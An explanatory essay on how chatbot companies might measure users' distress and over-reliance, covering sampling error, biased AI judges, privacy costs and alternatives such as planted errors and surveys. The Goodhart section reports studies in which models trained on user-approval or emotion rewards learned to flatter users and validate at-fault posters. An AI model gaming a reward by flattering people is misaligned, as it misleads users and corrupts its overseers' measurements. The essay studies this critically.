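Measuring specificity that precisely takes a lot of labelled conversations. With 1,000 correctly labelled conversations that do not warrant help, a specificity of 99 per cent has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, six times the rate the company is trying to measure. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 points takes about 38,000 such conversations, and the estimated rate could still be anywhere from zero to 0.21 per cent.

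Ordinary events can change the error rates. For example, the rater model might be updated, more novelists might start using the AI to write despairing characters, or users might pick up new writing habits, such as pasting in AI-written drafts or typing "I'm dead" to mean that something is funny.

Sharma and colleagues found that vulnerability rose among Claude users who gave feedback, but the rise is hard to interpret. If users had only become more willing to write about their problems, the monitor's sensitivity would have risen and produced the same trend. A shift towards the riskiest topics cannot explain the whole rise, because signs of disempowerment and the factors that go with it also became more common within those topics. A new Claude model is unlikely to be the only cause, because the increase was gradual.

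#### Why more conversations don't solve this

Averaging over many users cancels random errors, just as averaging over repeated runs does. Krzemińska and colleagues therefore suggest that scores too unstable to guide a live response to one user can still be useful in aggregate. But averaging does not remove an error that shifts every score in the same direction.

A very large sample can make such an error more convincing. With a million conversations in each month, a rise in the flagged rate from 1.089 to 1.189 per cent is more than six times its standard error. The company could be almost certain that the flagged rate had risen and still be wrong to conclude that its users had become more distressed.

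*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Pinterest built to deal with this problem. Each day, the system estimates the share of views that goes to content that breaks the company's rules. A language model labels a random sample in which risky and popular posts have a higher chance of selection, and the calculation corrects for those unequal chances. At a prevalence of 0.1 per cent, a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent makes about half of all detections false, so the team writes its prompts mainly to avoid false positives.

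People also label a random part of the daily sample so the team can see when the model's error rates change. The team retests the model on refreshed sets of expert-labelled examples. When the measured rate jumps, the team treats the jump as suspect, has the model relabel the same items and sends the most influential ones to experts. Dobi and colleagues add that buying more labels from the model doesn't help when labelling quality is the main problem.

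A chatbot company could copy most of this, but its human labels would be less informative. An expert can judge whether a post breaks a written rule, but cannot tell from "make it shorter" whether the writer is overloaded. Correcting a mental-state score against readers' labels would therefore estimate how often readers would think a user was distressed. To estimate how often users are distressed, the company would have to ask them.

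### Comparing two models

A company might randomly assign half its users to one model and the rest to another, then compare the two groups' scores. Because the groups would start out alike, a difference in their states would come from the models. But the models can also change how people write. A chatbot that asks "how are you feeling about this?" will get more users to mention distress than one that doesn't, even if its users are calmer.

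Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly a comparison between models can go wrong when a judge's errors depend on which model it is judging. Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 answered biology questions with known answers, and Mistral Large judged whether each answer was right. The judge's quality was measured as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgment. It scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

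| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw labels | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction, same error rates for both models | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction, separate error rates for each model | −0.2 (interval −63.5 to +52.8) |

Gemma was slightly better, but the judge made it look much worse, and correcting with shared error rates made the result even worse. The correction divides by the judge's quality, so when the judge is poor, a small mistake in the error rates causes a large error in the result. Estimating separate error rates no longer gave a precise but wrong result, though the interval was too wide to be useful.

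Fiedler recommends that anyone who compares models this way report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, and make weaker claims when these differ between models. For biology answers, both can be measured against an answer key, but to measure them for distress scores, a company would first have to collect users' own reports for each model, and it could then compare those reports directly.

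OpenAI's tests on fixed conversations give every model the same messages, so changes in users don't affect the comparison, but the tests don't track the users themselves.

### When the score becomes a target

Under Goodhart's law, a measure loses its value once people aim for it. If a company rewards a model for lower measured distress, the model can learn to calm people down, but it can also learn to change the subject whenever someone mentions a feeling. Rewarding it when users sound certain could teach it to flatter them. For example, the charity treasurer who asks "are you sure it's three years?" would sound more certain if the model replied "yes, good instinct, three years is exactly right" than if it suggested checking the regulator's website.

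*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot to get more heart emojis, which users leave on about 0.1 per cent of messages. Meta trained one model to predict hearts, then used those predictions as a reward in training versions of Llama, its language model, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with randomly assigned users, hearts rose by 9.7 per cent when this reward had a light weight and by 28 per cent when it had a heavier one. The replies also became more positive and bubbly, and scores for helpfulness and safety fell.

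People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. When training for hearts went too far, the chatbot started adding endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Yet across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the scores from the model that predicted hearts correlated at 0.95 with how often users actually left them. A signal can therefore be easy to predict and still be a bad target. Han and colleagues also supported their choice of hearts by showing that people who left more of them were more likely to be using the chatbot a week later. But people who had become emotionally dependent on the chatbot would also be more likely to return.

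#### Training on users' emotions

Hearts are a reaction to a reply, not an estimate of a mental state. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), from Tencent, is closer to the proposal. It simulates the user with another language model, which has a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. The simulated user updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 after each reply, and the final score is the reward. This training raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 13.3 to 79.2 on a test of emotional support. The test used the same kind of simulated user as the training, so the gain is better evidence that the model learned to raise the simulated user's score than that it would help real people.

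*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) investigated what else a model learns this way. In the Tencent system, 24.6 per cent of the simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The team varied this share from 0 to 50 per cent and tested the resulting models on 1,000 Reddit posts by people asking whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

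Before training, the model told 34 per cent of the at-fault posters that they had done nothing wrong. This figure rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users in the training, and did not change when the training included no such users. The models could still distinguish at-fault posters from the others about as well as before, but they approved of both groups more often. Asking for honesty barely helped, as the rate rose by 11 points for at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong and by 13 points for those who did not.

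The model had no direct information about which users wanted validation, so it validated everyone more. When the team stated each user's goal during training, the model instead approved of nearly all the users who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. Any company that plans to infer users' states and pass them to the model runs a similar risk, since the extra information could help the model identify which users to flatter.

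The problem persisted when the team replaced the emotion-score reward with an overall rating of the conversation from a model that was not told the user's goal. Raising the share of validation seekers from zero to 50 per cent still increased approval of at-fault posters who had asked for honesty by 13 points, compared with 17 under the emotion score. The user's pleasure was visible in the conversation, and the rater probably rewarded it. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and empathy hardly changed.

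The main experiment used one small model and simulated users, so the effect in real products may be weaker or stronger. But the general mechanism does not depend on simulation. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on a reward increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highest-rewarded answers. A company could check for this before training by collecting many answers to questions that contain a mistake and seeing whether the top-rated ones agree with the mistake unusually often.

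Using the score to choose among finished models also makes it less reliable, though less so than training on it does. Suppose ten versions of a chatbot are equally good and their distress scores differ only by random error. The best score will be better than the average by about 1.5 times the typical error. If a company releases the version with that score, most of the apparent improvement will probably disappear when the company measures again.

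Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that companies offer an optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being instead of their immediate approval. A longer horizon would help with flattery, since someone who acts on bad advice may regret it a month later. But the company would still need to measure well-being, and if it inferred well-being from text, the model could still learn to change what people write, over a longer period. It is safer to keep the mental-state score out of training and use it to look for side effects of training on something else.

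### Users who know, and harm that leaves no trace

Krzemińska and colleagues cite research by Eiband and colleagues in which people who expected a system to analyse their input stopped responding spontaneously and adjusted how they communicated. Chatbot users who learn that the company scores their distress might hide it, especially if they expect an interruption or a note on their account. Others might exaggerate to get a gentler reply.

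A chatbot will look safer if its users hide their distress. Suppose the true rate of distress stays at 0.1 per cent, but half of the users the monitor used to catch start hiding theirs, and its sensitivity falls from 90 to 45 per cent. A company that still assumes 90 per cent sensitivity will estimate a rate of about 0.05 per cent and may credit its latest model with halving distress. Keeping the monitoring secret would avoid this, but would also deny people the chance to object.

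Some harm never appears in the text. Morrin lists lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people, all of which can get worse while every message looks harmless. The treasurer who pasted the wrong retention period also left no sign of the mistake. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge for customer-transaction agents that recognised only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. It flagged nothing in one set of conversations, a result compatible with almost any true failure rate. Likewise, when a monitor of users' mental state flags nothing, users may be fine or the monitor may be failing to detect the problem.

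### The privacy cost and the case for monitoring

A monitor that estimates users' depression creates a sensitive record of something they have not chosen to tell the company, even when they only asked for help with a spreadsheet. The record may also be wrong. In the base-rate example, 999 of every 100,000 conversations would carry a false warning about the user's mental state. A leak, a court order or a later decision to use the scores for advertising could harm people whether or not their scores were accurate.

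Tracking a trend intrudes on users' privacy much less than intervening with individuals. An intervention requires a score linked to a specific person, but to track a trend, the company can score a random sample, keep the totals and delete the rest. Pinterest's labels trigger no action against any post or user, and the system works without user identities. A chatbot company could adopt the same rule, except for explicit statements of immediate danger, where the possible benefit justifies acting on an individual message.

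Ibrahim and colleagues argue that evidence of over-reliance is scarce partly because there are few good ways to measure it, and that waiting for widespread harm would be a mistake because some harms, such as lost skills, develop slowly. They also point out that better AI makes errors rarer but more convincing, and that regulators can't enforce limits on over-reliance without a way to detect it. These are strong reasons to measure over-reliance, but weaker reasons to infer mental states, because a company can often measure over-reliance more directly.

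### Other ways to monitor over-reliance

| Method | What it can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, with consent | How often people accept wrong answers | Volunteers who expect errors may check more |
| Checking and editing | Whether people open sources, ask follow-up questions or change the text | Not checking does no harm when the answer is right |
| Brief surveys | How people feel and what they did with an answer | People can't report errors they never noticed |
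| Audits with fresh labels | Whether an automated score still has the same error rates | Readers can't see a mental state |

**Planted errors** come closest to measuring the over-reliance rate. A company could ask users for permission to include an occasional harmless mistake in an answer, see whether they accept it, and correct it before they act on it. It would need about 1,400 planted errors for each model, each shown to a different person, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 30 to 35 per cent between two models. The test should also include correct answers, because otherwise a model that makes users reject everything would look ideal. It would be unethical for questions about medicine or self-harm, where a correction might come too late.

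**Checking and editing** are easier to record. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking whether people click on sources and how much they change the AI's text before using it. Both measures show how people handle an answer, so interpreting them doesn't require a theory about the person's mood. They can also become bad targets, since a model could get more clicks by adding unnecessary links. A company should therefore occasionally compare them with results from tests that use planted errors.

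Brief surveys let people describe their own state. Morrin suggests asking after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue. A question a week later could ask whether they used the advice and how it turned out. Surveys work well for common experiences. With 1,000 answers from randomly chosen users, the margin of error for something that affects 10 per cent of people is about 2 points, if those who don't answer are similar to those who do. But if something affects 0.1 per cent, the company should expect only one of those 1,000 people to report it. Morrin proposes that clinicians report suspected cases of severe harm and that consenting patients donate their transcripts for comparison with their health records.

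A company that keeps using an automated score needs to audit it with newly labeled conversations, because old ones can't show whether users have started writing differently. For mental states, the new labels should come from users' own answers. A fixed set of old conversations can show whether a new rater model gives different scores, and the company should run the old and new raters side by side before switching.

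Text scores can also make a survey more precise. Fiedler describes a method that starts from a small set of trusted labels and uses the automated score only to adjust them:

estimate = survey average + λ × (average score of all users − average score of those surveyed)

The company chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a useless score gets a λ of about zero and barely affects the estimate. If the survey is random and the company has scores for a very large number of other users, the adjustment reduces the variance of the estimate by a proportion r², where r is the correlation between score and survey answer. A correlation of 0.67, as good as the depression estimates from Ash, would improve precision as much as collecting about 80 per cent more survey answers. With a correlation of 0.10, the best result for typed words in the Dutch study, the gain would be equivalent to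 1 per cent more answers, or ten extra in a survey of 1,000.
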